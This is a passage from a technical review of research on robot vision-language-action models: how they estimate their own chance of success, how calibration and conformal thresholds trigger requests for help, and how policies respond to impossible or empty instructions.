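| Both merged models repeat the original VLM's forecasts | Merging restored the old opinions and nothing more |
| Both forecast better than the original VLM, but the correlation is near zero | The models gained general knowledge of the tasks |
| The correlation is clearly positive | The answers contain information about each policy |
| The correlation is near zero for the answers but positive for the probes | The information exists but doesn't reach the words |

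The last result would be a good reason to train the model on the outcomes of its own attempts, because the model would already contain information it could use in its answers.

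## Training one model to act and to predict its success

Restoring a VLA's language ability lets it answer questions again, but doesn't teach it how often its own movements succeed. To learn that, it needs training data that show how attempts turned out. Developers have trained robot models, or predictors alongside them, to estimate several quantities, from the number of steps left in an attempt to how closely a movement resembles a demonstration. Few of these estimates are of the chance of success, q.

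### Predicting the steps that remain

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, trained one VLM to do two jobs. They started from PaLI, a Google VLM with 3 billion parameters, and wrote actions as tokens in the same way as RT-2. Text in the prompt specifies whether the model should output an action or the number of steps left until the robot reaches its goal. For a demonstration that reaches goal g at step t′, the two losses at an earlier step t are

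L_action = −ln p(aₜ | oₜ, g)

L_steps = −ln p(t′ − t | oₜ, g).

For a robot that pushes blocks around a table, the model has a separate token for each of 50 bins covering waiting times from 0 to 100 steps, and it predicts a probability for each bin. In a simulated task where two arms fit a peg into a socket, the predicted distribution was narrow just before the peg went in. When the policy let go of the peg too early, the distribution spread into several peaks, corresponding to quick and slow recoveries. It also widened when the socket began to slip from the gripper, although the slip was barely visible from one camera and invisible from the others.

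In a second stage, the robot practises without anyone scoring its attempts. The reward for an action is the drop in the expected number of remaining steps, d:

r = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g).

If the estimate falls from 40 steps to 37, the reward is 3. If the robot then knocks the block away and the estimate rises to 60, the reward is −23. The software ends the attempt as a success when the estimate falls below a small threshold. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this much more reliable than training the model to classify each image as a success or not.

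| Setting | Success before practice | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Real robots pushing blocks | 62–63% | 87–88% |
| Model trained on real data, practising in a simulator | 22% | 59% |
| Real robots pushing a banana | 63% | 85% |

On the real block tasks, practice added about 3% to the number of episodes, and one person could watch all the robots. In one comparison, adding 10% more robot time for practice raised success from 45% to 75%, while eight times as many demonstrations raised it to 60%. In the banana task, the robot had to learn a new way of pushing, because a banana tends to spin when pushed and the training data contained no bananas.

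These experiments show that the step estimates are good enough to guide practice, but they don't test the estimates as forecasts of success. During practice, a frozen earlier copy of the model supplies the rewards while a separate copy learns to act. The two copies may come from different checkpoints because the model's abilities to estimate steps and to act can peak at different times in training.

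### When success comes and whether it will

The data for the peg task contain only successful attempts. A model trained on them can learn how long success takes when it comes, but it never sees an attempt that fails for good. The probability of succeeding after exactly T more steps has two factors:

P(success after T steps | o) = P(Y = 1 | o) · P(T | Y = 1, o).

The first factor is q, and training on successes alone fits only the second. Suppose a robot reaches a state with a loose grip 100 times and a state with a firm grip 100 times, and every successful attempt takes another 30 steps from either state:

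| | Loose grip | Firm grip |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 100 attempts | 20 | 95 |
| Steps left in each successful attempt | 30 | 30 |
| Forecast after training on successes only | 30 steps | 30 steps |
| Forecast after training on all attempts, with a token for "never" | 80% "never" | 5% "never" |

With only successes in the data, the model gives the same forecast for both states. If the developers kept the failures and labelled them with a "never" token, q would be one minus the probability of that token. As a related improvement, Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest collecting and labelling the robot's own attempts to train the step estimator.

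An estimator trained only on successes may still rank states fairly well by their chance of success, because risk and delay tend to go together. A loose grip, for example, often leads to a slower success because the robot has to grasp the object again. But even if the peg has rolled off the table, the estimator must assign all its probability to finite waiting times, so it cannot represent the chance that the robot never succeeds. The time-remaining probe that Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted to successful demonstrations has the same limitation.

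### Progress as a second output

*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes VLAC, a model that both generates robot movements and estimates progress toward a goal. It writes each movement as text, with distances in millimetres and rotations in degrees. Given two images and a different prompt, it writes a score for how much closer the second image is to the goal than the first. It can also output whether the robot has finished the task.

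Its training data include more than 3,000 hours of video of people, 1,200 hours of public robot data and 15 hours of the team's own recordings. Nobody had to score progress by hand, because the labels come from the order of the frames. In a video of T frames, the progress from frame i to a frame Δt later is

c = Δt / (T − i).

In a 100-frame video, going from frame 20 to frame 60 completes 40 of the remaining 80 frames, so the score c is 50%. Showing the same images in reverse gives a negative score. Zhai and colleagues set the score to 0 for frames that barely differ and for some videos that they paired with the wrong instruction. For the completion question, they labelled frames from the first 80% of a video as unfinished and frames from the last 5% as finished.

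These labels assume that every video shows a successful and efficient attempt. A reversed video of someone placing a bowl can teach the model that taking the bowl away undoes progress, but not that a broken bowl ends the attempt. VLAC's output therefore measures change in progress, not the chance of success.

VLAC's progress estimates do differ between successful and failed attempts. On a separate set of videos, with one reference example, the estimates matched the order of the frames more closely in successful attempts, scoring 0.89, than in failed ones, which scored 0.44. This score combines results from videos played forwards and backwards, and a perfect score is 1. The test used finished recordings, so it doesn't show how early the model could have predicted a failure.

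Learning about progress also seems to have improved the robot's actions. VLAC succeeded in an average of 75% of attempts at five real tasks, compared with 16% for a version without the progress pretraining and 27% for π0. Without that pretraining, the model sometimes moved on to placing an object it hadn't picked up. The improvement suggests that acting and judging progress can draw on the same features, which is encouraging for self-prediction. However, the pretraining also gave the model thousands of hours of extra video, which may account for some of the gain.

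With practice, the robots' success rate on four real-world tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts, though each measurement used only ten trials. A single VLAC model can both act and assess progress, but Zhai and colleagues used a 2-billion-parameter version to act and a separate 8-billion-parameter version to score progress and detect completion, so the acting model learned from another model's assessments.

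The learning algorithm also used a small value output, which predicts the progress rewards still to come. This is closer to a forecast than the progress score is, but it still measures progress rather than the chance of success. An attempt that is certain to get halfway could have the same value as one with an even chance of finishing the task or making no progress.

### A separate value function trained on failures

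Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used separate models to act and to predict success. The policy, a Physical Intelligence model, has a 4-billion-parameter backbone. Its value function is a second VLM with a 670-million-parameter backbone, which receives the same images and instructions. After initial training on demonstrations, developers also fine-tune it on the robot's successes and failures.

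A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. Every step before the end costs 1, and failure costs an additional large amount C. The value of a state is the negative of the expected total cost:

V = −[q · T_s + (1 − q) · (T_f + C)],

where T_s is the average number of steps left in attempts that succeed and T_f the average in attempts that fail. Unlike a step estimate trained only on successes, V depends on q. But it also depends on speed, so it isn't a probability of success. Suppose a failure costs 1,000 in total. A robot with a 90% chance of succeeding in 100 steps has an expected cost of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 190. So does a robot that is certain to succeed in 190 steps.

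The value function gives a probability for each of 201 possible values as well as this average, and these probabilities would differ between the two robots. One would have 10% of its probability near the value for failure, and the other would have none there. If C is large enough to separate failures from slow successes, an engineer could add up the probability near the failure value and read the sum as the chance of failure. This estimate would still need testing against outcomes. Amin and colleagues used the value function to choose training signals for the policy, which doesn't test whether the estimate is accurate.

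The software first calculates an action's advantage, which measures how much better the attempt went after the action than the value function had predicted. If the advantage is above a threshold, the software adds "Advantage: positive" to the prompt for that training example. Otherwise, it adds "Advantage: negative". When the robot runs, the prompt normally includes "Advantage: positive". On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

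A separate value function has practical advantages for an operator who wants a forecast. It doesn't need the policy to keep any language ability, and training it can't change the policy's weights. But it learns about the policy only from past attempts, and the policy receives a judgement about its actions as an input without ever having to produce one.

### Quality labels are instructions

π0.7 takes this use of labels further. Its training prompts can include an episode's length, rounded to the nearest 500 steps, as well as the quality scores and mistake labels. At run time, Ai and colleagues set the length to the 15th percentile for the task, which asks for a faster attempt than most of those on record. "Speed: 2000" may look like a forecast of the time needed, but it is a target.

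With the labels, developers can train on failed and clumsy attempts without teaching the policy to reproduce them by default. A version of π0.7 trained without the labels did worse on all four tasks in the comparison, especially in successes per hour. The labelled model has evidently learned which movements go with good attempts, so it might also be able to estimate its chance of success.

Bayes' rule shows why that doesn't follow. The probability that the policy chooses action a and then succeeds can be written in two ways:

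p(a | o) · p(success | o, a) = p(success | o) · p(a | o, success).

Rearranging gives

p(a | o, success) / p(a | o) = p(success | o, a) / p(success | o).

The left-hand side is the ratio of an action's probability with the success label to its probability without it. A policy trained with labels can learn both probabilities. The right-hand side ranks actions by their chance of success, because its denominator is the same for every action in a given scene. But the operator wants that denominator, q, and can't get it from the ratio.

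Suppose a policy without labels chooses actions A and B equally often in two scenes:

| | Easy scene | Nearly hopeless scene |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after A | 90% | 2% |
| Chance of success after B | 45% | 1% |
| Overall chance of success | 67.5% | 1.5% |
| Probability of A with the label "success" | 67% | 67% |
| Probability of B with the label "success" | 33% | 33% |

With the label, the policy behaves the same way in both scenes, so its actions don't distinguish a task it usually completes from one it almost never does. The same is true with a quality score of 5 or a positive advantage.

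Ai and colleagues sometimes strengthen the effect of the labels by comparing the model's output with and without them and moving the action further in the direction of the difference. In terms of probabilities, the difference is

∇ₐ ln p(a | o, success) − ∇ₐ ln p(a | o) = ∇ₐ ln p(success | o, a),

where ∇ₐ is the rate of change as the action changes. The overall chance of success drops out because it doesn't depend on the action. So the calculation works just as well for a robot that is about to fail whatever it does.

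The labels could still help a model learn to forecast. Developers would have to remove them from the prompt and train the model to predict them, for example by showing it the first image of an attempt and asking what quality score the attempt would get. π0.7's failed and low-quality episodes would be useful because they include outcomes missing from successful demonstrations.

### Checking actions with token probabilities

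Other researchers have used the policy's token probabilities instead. A policy with an action expert doesn't produce action-token probabilities by default. *Enabling VLA Action Self-Verification via VLM Token Probability Bucketing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds them with a method called TokenPB. During training, the action expert learns to produce continuous movements while the backbone learns to predict the same demonstrated movements as short sequences of tokens.

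When the robot runs, the action expert proposes 16 movements. The software converts each one into a sequence of L tokens c₁ to c_L, and the backbone scores it by the average log-probability of those tokens:

score = (1/L) · Σⱼ ln p(cⱼ | o, c₁, …, cⱼ₋₁).

The robot carries out the movement with the highest score. On LIBERO, both the extra training and the choice among candidates helped a policy built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

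| Training and choice of movement | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|
| No token loss, one movement | 91.9% |
| With token loss, one movement | 93.2% |
| With token loss, best of 16 | 96.8% |

On real robots, choosing among 16 movements raised success by an average of 17.1 points over taking a single movement from the same model. Scoring the candidates added less than 0.2 seconds, even with 64 of them.

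A TokenPB score measures how typical a movement is of demonstrations in similar situations. A score of −0.5 means that the movement's tokens have a typical probability of about 61%, not that the robot has a 61% chance of success. Zhao and colleagues found higher scores in successful attempts than in failed ones, so the score contains some information about success. But choosing a movement only requires comparing candidates in the same scene, and one of the 16 candidates will have the highest score even if the object is out of reach.

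Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, trained action-token probabilities directly on outcomes. The starting point was OpenVLA and the average probability of its seven chosen tokens, the same confidence measure that Zollo and Zemel had tested. Each training example pairs a moment from a successful attempt with a moment from a failed attempt at the same task, at about the same fraction of the way through. If their confidences are c⁺ and c⁻, the loss is

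L = [max(0, 0.2 − c⁺ + c⁻)]².

With confidences of 0.70 for the successful attempt and 0.65 for the failed one, the loss is 0.15², or 0.0225. It falls to zero once the confidence for the successful attempt is at least 0.2 higher.

Godwin trained on 350 simulated attempts and tested on 100 other starting positions. The probability of the least confident token, used as the score, had an AUROC of 0.45 before training and 0.73 after. Using the average that the training had targeted as the score gave 0.74 after training. A linear probe on the original policy's activations reached 0.64, but its difference from 0.74 could be due to chance in a test of this size.

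The policy's success rate fell from 58% to an average of 55% across three training runs. One run stayed at 58%, so the drop may be chance, but it could also be a real effect of the training. The token probabilities trained to report success also determine the robot's movements, so the training can change what the robot does. For instance, a correct movement may lose probability because something later in the attempt went wrong. Training the model to report success in a separate answer in words would not have to change the action probabilities.

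CalVLA's confidence is also not a calibrated probability. Its loss depends only on the difference between two confidences, so 0.9 and 0.7 give the same loss as 0.3 and 0.1.

### Rewarding an agent for accurate forecasts

In October 2026, Hathidara trained agents to state their chance of success. The agents worked in text environments, so the results don't directly concern VLAs. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. On each turn, the agent wrote an action and then a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the whole attempt would succeed.

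After the attempt, the calibration reward for each stated probability c was

r = 1 − (c − Y)².

If the true chance is p, the expected reward is

E[r] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²,

which is highest when c = p. With a true chance of 30%, for example, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average and stating 90% earns 0.43. The agent made six attempts at each task, and the training algorithm reinforced outputs that did better than the average for those six attempts, in both task success and forecasting.

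Hathidara tried four variants of this reward. The AUROC figures below cover only the first three turns of each attempt, so the agent gets no credit for detecting that an attempt has gone on for a long time.

| Measure | Untrained agent | Four trained variants |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, all turns | 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Brier score, all turns | 0.250 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
| AUROC, all tasks together | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
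| AUROC between tasks | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| AUROC within tasks | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Task success | 20% | 19% to 20% |

Most of the large improvement in calibration comes from learning that success is rare. Failed attempts take more turns, so only 5.7% of all turns belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always predicted a 5.7% chance of success would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, about the same as the worst trained variant's and not much worse than the best's. In the first three turns, the trained variants had Brier scores of 0.137 to 0.157, compared with 0.161 for the best constant forecast.

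The AUROC figures show a narrower gain. Between-task AUROC measures whether the agent gives higher average confidence to the tasks it is more likely to complete. It rose in all four variants, though only one increase was statistically significant. Within-task AUROC, which measures whether the agent can tell a successful attempt from a failed attempt at the same task, didn't reliably improve.

The agent mainly learned to recognise difficult tasks sooner. On the first turn, before the game had responded to any action, the AUROC over all tasks rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70 with training. In one check where the untrained agent always chose its most likely output, it put its chance of success at 50% on the first turn of all 64 tasks.

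The same training gave a different result in TextWorld, another text game. AUROC within tasks rose by 0.27 on the first turn and by 0.07 over the first three turns, but showed no gain over the full attempt. All attempts at a task begin with the same text, so the first-turn improvement must come from the action the agent just wrote. This suggests that an agent can learn to judge its own choice before seeing the result, at least in some environments.

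There are two complications. Each variant had only one training run, and each included a bonus that changed how the agent should spread its confidence. In the simplest variant, the bonus was 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is largest at 50%. Adding it to the Brier reward moves the best answer from p to

c = (p + 0.2) / 1.4.

The agent would then get the highest reward by stating 14% for a task it was sure to fail and 86% for one it was sure to complete. This may explain why the two variants with this bonus had an ECE of about 0.11, compared with about 0.05 for the two with a different bonus.

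Including a confidence reward in training may matter more than which one is used. Hathidara trained models on recorded attempts at online shopping tasks. Six different confidence rewards gave AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.88, with overlapping margins of error, while training without one gave 0.56.

### What would carry over to a VLA

The Brier reward requires only a stated probability and an outcome, so in principle it would work for any VLA that can still write a number. It could train the model's answer in words without changing the action expert. Amin and colleagues describe the difficulty of applying the usual reinforcement learning methods to flow matching, which doesn't supply a convenient probability for each movement. Training only the answer would avoid that difficulty.

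The number of attempts would be a bigger obstacle. The text agent trained for 120 rounds, with six attempts at each of four tasks per round, or 2,880 attempts in total. At two minutes per attempt, including resetting the scene, that would take one robot 96 hours. Simulated attempts are much faster, but a forecast trained in a simulator may not be calibrated on a real arm.

A VLA that nearly always succeeds would also learn slowly. Suppose it completes 95% of its attempts. If it always stated a 95% chance of success, its average reward would already be 0.9525 out of a possible 1, so learning to predict which attempts will fail could add at most 0.0475. Developers could add harder scenes to the training to get more failures, then correct the forecasts for the mix of scenes the robot meets in use.

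The weak results within tasks matter less for a robot than they may seem to. In the text games, every attempt at a task starts from the same situation, whereas a robot's attempts at the same task usually start with objects in different places. Each of the robot's starting scenes is more like a separate task in Hathidara's experiment, so training that helps a model recognize difficult tasks might also help it recognize difficult starting positions.

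During an attempt, however, the robot needs to notice when it is going wrong, and the only evidence that this training helps comes from the early turns of TextWorld. Robots would also have to judge grip and position from images, which is a different skill from reading a game's replies.

The experiment also does not show that the agent used private knowledge of itself, since a second model trained on the same records might have predicted the agent's success just as well. The two-checkpoint comparison could test this in a VLA if both checkpoints received the same forecast training and a spectator model received the same outcome data.

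### When the policy outgrows its labels

A forecast trained on outcomes describes the policy that produced them. If the policy keeps improving, the labels go stale. Suppose a policy succeeds in 40% of attempts when developers collect the outcomes, and a model learns to forecast exactly 40%. Further training then raises the success rate to 90%. The forecast is now 50 points too low, and its Brier score on new attempts is

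0.9 × 0.1 + (0.4 − 0.9)² = 0.34,

compared with 0.09 for a correct forecast of 90%.

Adding new attempts to the old ones only partly solves the problem. If 500 old attempts succeeded 40% of the time and 100 new ones succeeded 90% of the time, the pooled success rate is 48%, far below the current 90%. Amin and colleagues say their value function similarly comes to reflect both the demonstrations and the policies that collected the later data. They retrain it in each round on all the data collected so far for the task, so it moves towards the new policy without fully matching it.

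Ghasemipour and colleagues don't update their estimator during practice, so it continues to predict how long the demonstrator would need, even after the robot has become faster. This is reasonable for a reward, because the robot can still learn from whether the estimate goes up or down. They also argue that the fixed estimator keeps the robot close to situations that the demonstrator handled well. But an operator who read the estimate as the time the current policy still needs could be badly wrong.

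CalVLA has the same problem on a smaller scale. Godwin collected the training outcomes from the original OpenVLA, but training then changed the policy's action probabilities. The test used new attempts by the changed policy, so the AUROC of 0.74 shows that the ranking still held after this change. A larger change might disrupt the ranking, since Sun and colleagues found that further training can help a policy in some scenes and hurt it in others.

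Hathidara trained on fresh attempts in every round, which keeps the labels close to the current policy. But each update changes the policy slightly, so the labels describe the policy as it was before the update. When the same weights both act and forecast, a final round of training to correct the forecast would change the policy again.

One solution is to finish training the policy, freeze it, and collect a last set of outcomes. Developers could then train the forecast in a small set of extra weights, such as a LoRA adapter, that the software switches on only when someone asks a question, so the robot's movements would stay the same. If the forecasts had become too high or too low only on average, even 50 new attempts would help, since they would measure a 90% success rate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Finding out which scenes had become easier or harder would take many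 more attempts.

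## Using a success estimate to refuse, stop or ask for help

A forecast helps only if it changes what the robot or its operator does next. An impossible task should be the easiest case. If someone asks for a mug and there is no mug, the chance of success, q, is zero for every policy, and the robot should stay still.

### Instructions that no robot could carry out

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six VLA checkpoints trained on LIBERO, including π0.5 and versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. They used the Goal suite, in which only the instruction distinguishes the ten tasks, and ran each checkpoint from the same 200 starting scenes. An episode counted as holding still if the arm moved less than 5 cm, touched nothing and completed nothing.

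With an empty instruction, all six checkpoints started moving in all 200 episodes. Five of them completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94% of episodes. π0.5 had the highest rate and most often put the bowl on the plate. A standard benchmark would not have shown this because it scores only the task assigned to each scene, which π0.5 completed in 9% of episodes.

Jang and colleagues also gave two GR00T checkpoints impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither checkpoint ever held still, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of episodes. The instruction did affect which task they did, since they completed a different, feasible task in the same scene in 92% and 96% of episodes when told to do it.

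Ordinary training explains much of this. Every demonstration pairs an instruction with a movement, and some developers delete the moments when the robot stands still. The training data therefore contains no example in which the right action is to do nothing.

The researchers tried three remedies:

- They put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. This stopped none of the six checkpoints, and one of them, SmolVLA, fell from 75.5% success on valid instructions to 1%.
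- They compared the policy's first planned movement with the one it would make under an empty instruction, and held the arm still if the two differed by no more than random variation. For five checkpoints, this held the arm in at least 96% of episodes without a real task and in at most 5% of valid ones. For π0.5, it wrongly held the arm in 22% of valid episodes.
- They fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 three times, replacing 15% of the instructions with empty, neutral or random text and training the robot to hold still on those examples. The new policies never completed a task on such inputs, although the arm often drifted more than 5 cm in two of the three.

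When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, the three fine-tuned policies never held still, as they should have. They completed some task in 66% to 70% of episodes, compared with 63.5% without the special training. They had learned to recognise a missing instruction but not an impossible one. Comparing movements has a similar weakness, since "eat the cream cheese" may well change the planned movement even though it is impossible to carry out.

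These experiments measured movement and didn't collect success estimates from the policies. A policy might encode that a request is impossible but reach for something anyway, because its training didn't connect that information to the decision to start.

### Failing is not refusing

A robot that fails at an impossible task may still have tried to do it. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) alters LIBERO instructions so that they contradict themselves, name missing objects, describe the scene wrongly or require something physically impossible. The benchmark has 1,413 such cases, each with and without a prompt to check the instruction first, for a total of 2,826 tasks. For each one, the same model also attempts the original, valid task from the same start.

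The table shows results for five of the eight VLAs tested, without the extra prompt. The last two columns cover only failures where the model had completed the valid version. "Approach" is how much closer the robot's hand came to the original object, as a share of how much closer it came in the valid attempt.

| Model | Valid task completed | Original task completed despite the conflict | Approach in failures | Reduction in movement in failures |
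|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 69% | 37% |
| π0 | 93.1% | 57.6% | 69% | 13% |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 74% | 18% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 59% | 19% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 68% | 20% |

When OpenVLA failed, the robot's hand still made most of its usual approach to the object, even though OpenVLA looks the most cautious by completion rate alone. Hou and colleagues call this pattern Failed Persistence, though they note that failures varied widely and not all fit it. π0.5 hardly responded to contradictions within an instruction, completing the original task in 93.8% of those cases, compared with 95.0% when the instruction was valid.

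The prompt to check the instruction didn't consistently move any model towards stopping. With the prompt, π0-FAST's completion rate fell by 20.8 percentage points on the original tasks under conflict, but it also fell by 38.8 points on the valid tasks. The prompt seems to have disrupted the policy in general.

Hou and colleagues also describe IVA (Hsieh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier attempt to train refusal in which a VLA learns to detect a false premise and clarify or correct it before acting. This training uses examples of requests with false premises, which ordinary robot data lack. The GR00T results suggest that the training set should include impossible requests worded like ordinary instructions, because otherwise the model may learn to recognize impossible requests only by their wording.

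Even a robot that detects false premises needs an estimate of q to decide when to ask for help. For example, the requested mug may be there, so the instruction has no false premise, but the robot's policy may drop the mug nine times out of ten.

### Setting an alarm from past failures

Suppose a failure costs F minutes of cleaning up, a request for help costs H minutes of the operator's time, and help always prevents the failure. Asking is worthwhile when

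(1 − q) · F > H.

If F is 20 and H is 1, the robot should ask whenever q is below 95%. This rule needs calibrated forecasts, because a robot that states 97% before every attempt will never ask, however often it fails.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past results instead, so the stated numbers don't have to be calibrated. The version for detecting failures works like this:

1. Collect n failed attempts, and note the probability of success that the robot stated before each.
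2. Choose the share of failures to detect, 1 − ε.
3. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number.
4. Take the k-th smallest of the stated probabilities as the threshold τ. From then on, the robot asks for help whenever it states τ or less.

The guarantee is that

P(stated probability ≤ τ | the attempt would fail without help) ≥ 1 − ε.

The method assumes that the old failures and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. If the stated probabilities for 19 old failures and the next one are sorted, the next one is therefore equally likely to take any of the 20 places. For a detection target of 90%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The new failure triggers the alarm if it takes one of the lowest 18 places. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%, and ties can only raise it.

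Now suppose the robot had stated 0.9 before 15 of the 19 failures, 0.8 before three and 0.5 before one. When these values are sorted from smallest to largest, the 18th is 0.9, so the robot has to ask for help whenever it states 0.9 or less.

If the robot also states 0.9 before most of its successes, the alarm is useless. Imagine that it makes 100 more attempts with these results:

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
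|---|---|---|---|
| States 0.9 or less and asks for help | 63 | 27 | 90 |
| States more than 0.9 and goes ahead | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The alarm detects 27 of the 30 failures, as promised. But 30% of the attempts without an alarm fail, the same as the overall failure rate. Calling the operator at random in 90% of attempts would do just as well.

Lowering the detection target doesn't help much. To bring the threshold down to 0.8, the operator would have to accept k = 4, which guarantees detecting only 20% of failures. This robot's estimates don't distinguish failures from successes well enough. If another robot stated 0.6 or less before 18 of its 19 failures and 0.9 before most of its successes, the same rule would give a threshold of at most 0.6 and would rarely interrupt a success.

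Poor calibration, by contrast, makes no difference here. Halving every stated probability would also halve the threshold, so the robot would ask for help before the same attempts. The recalibration that Yang and colleagues used in *EmbodiedMonitor* wouldn't change these alarms either, provided it kept the forecasts in the same order.

### The limits of the guarantee

The 90% is an average over the sets of 19 failures that the operator might have collected, so any one set can give a threshold that is too low. If there are no ties, about one set in twelve produces an alarm that detects less than 80% of future failures.

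The method also needs enough failures. For a 90% target, n has to be at least 9, because otherwise k is larger than n and the robot would always have to ask. A robot that fails in 5% of attempts would need about 180 attempts to collect nine failures, and about 380 to collect 19.

Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet in practice. A new kitchen, a different camera position or more fine-tuning can change which attempts fail and the chance of success the robot states before them. For example, if further training removes the failures that were easy to predict, the remaining ones may have higher estimates that stay above the old threshold. An operator could recalibrate after each change, but would first have to wait for new failures.

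### Learning to ask from action tokens

In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) compared conformal thresholds with a trained help predictor on a VLA. They fine-tuned π0-FAST for a real arm in a toy kitchen and recorded its attempts. For each action token, they calculated four measures of uncertainty, including the token's negative log-probability and the entropy of its distribution, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many tokens. A small network used these values from a stretch of movement to estimate whether the robot needed help at that step. The network's output is a trained value estimate, not a self-report in words, and the method works only with policies that output action tokens.

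An expert marked every step that didn't advance the task, and the network was trained on these labels. The conformal method used the same labels to set a threshold on average uncertainty, meant to miss at most 20% of the steps where the robot needed help.

| Method | Steps needing help that it detected | Alarms that were right | Detected in altered scenes | Right in altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
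| Conformal threshold on entropy | 82% | 32% | 75% | 45% |
| INSIGHT network | 78% | 80% | 43% | 73% |

In familiar scenes, the conformal threshold met its target of 80%, but two thirds of its alarms were false. The network detected almost as many of the steps that needed help and raised far fewer false alarms. Single tokens or averages evidently lose information in the whole sequence. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues found the same for OpenVLA.

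When Karli and colleagues judged whole episodes instead of individual steps, the conformal threshold flagged every episode, so it caught all the failures but also interrupted every success. This is probably because an episode contains many steps and one alarm is enough to flag it. An operator who wants a guarantee per attempt should therefore calibrate on the most alarming step of each past attempt, not on all steps separately.

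The altered scenes had objects in new places or objects the robot hadn't seen, which meant the old and new attempts were no longer exchangeable, so the conformal threshold fell somewhat short of its target. Most of the network's alarms were correct, but it missed more than half of the steps that needed help.

Labeling every step is slow and partly subjective, so Karli and colleagues also trained a version on only each episode's outcome. In a real-time test, this version asked for help at 0.8% of the steps in successful attempts and 10.5% of the steps in failed ones. The version trained on step labels asked for help at 4.7% and 47% of the steps, respectively, and its first request in failed attempts came about two steps earlier. An operator would have to choose between fewer interruptions and earlier warnings.

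The network also transferred fairly well to another checkpoint. After training on a larger set of attempts in the toy kitchen, it was 82% accurate on LIBERO attempts by a separately fine-tuned π0-FAST policy, compared with 94% for a network trained on LIBERO attempts. Some of the link between token uncertainty and failure therefore isn't specific to one checkpoint, which would help an operator whose policy keeps changing.

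### Acting, asking or retraining

An alarm doesn't show what kind of help the robot needs. If the user's request is ambiguous, a short answer is enough, but if the policy can't do the task, an answer won't help. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a system that distinguishes these cases, which they call Uncertainty-aware Policy Steering:

1. The robot's policy proposes ten movements from the current scene.
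2. A world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will change, generates the images that would follow from each movement.
3. A Gemini model describes each predicted result in words.
4. Another Gemini model estimates how likely each description is to match the user's request, with "none of the above" as an extra option.
5. The software keeps every option whose probability is above a conformal cut-off.

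If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user a question. If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes over and corrects the movement, and the system trains a small additional policy on the correction.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that puts a block into a hole. With a cut-off of 0.3, chosen here as an example, their probabilities would lead to these responses:

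| Request | Block misses | Back left hole | Back right hole | None | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back left hole | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Act |
| Hole on the side of my dominant hand | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.15 | Ask "left or right?" |
| Front left hole | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.87 | Request a correction |

The cut-off comes from 80 calibration tasks with known answers. Later scenes depend on earlier choices, so the decisions within a task aren't exchangeable. Yuan and colleagues therefore give each task a single score based on the lowest probability the model assigned to any correct option at any stage. In at least 85% of new tasks drawn from the same distribution, the options that remain should include all the correct ones.

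The size of the set depends on how good the probabilities are. When Gemini simply wrote a probability for each option, it was often overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning, which had helped GPT-4V in Minecraft, often made this system ask about almost everything. The best method made the model list what the user might have meant before it judged the options:

P(option | request) = Σ P(option | meaning) · P(meaning | request).

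Suppose the user asks for the block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements put it in the right-hand hole. If the model assigns a 10% probability to the user being left-handed, "none of the above" gets about 10% instead of almost nothing.

On a real robot arm that sorted a cup into one of two bins, the calibrated system succeeded in 65% of trials with ambiguous instructions, compared with 50% for an earlier system without calibration. With clear instructions, the rates were 85% and 80%. Each rate comes from only 20 trials, so the calibrated system had three more successes with ambiguous instructions and one more with clear ones. After training on human corrections, success rose to 80% with ambiguous instructions and 90% with clear ones.

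The guarantee covers which options remain, not whether the robot succeeds. It also depends on the descriptions matching what the movements would do. If the world model wrongly predicts that a cup will land in the bin, the system can confidently choose a movement that fails.

This system judges the predicted results of the policy's own proposals, which gives it evidence about that particular policy that a VLM shown only a starting image lacks. Yuan and colleagues trained the world model for the real tasks on 350 recorded attempts, 250 of them by the policy itself. They tested a small image-based policy without a language backbone, but say that a VLA could replace it if it can propose varied movements. After training the policy on corrections, they recalibrate the system because the new policy proposes different movements.

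### Google DeepMind's test for supervising models

The feasibility benchmark that Parada announced with Gemini Robotics 2 is called ASIMOV-Agentic, and it also covers asking for help. The company's benchmark page, Google DeepMind's *Evals*, lists four abilities that it tests:

- refusing tasks that break operating rules
- triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close
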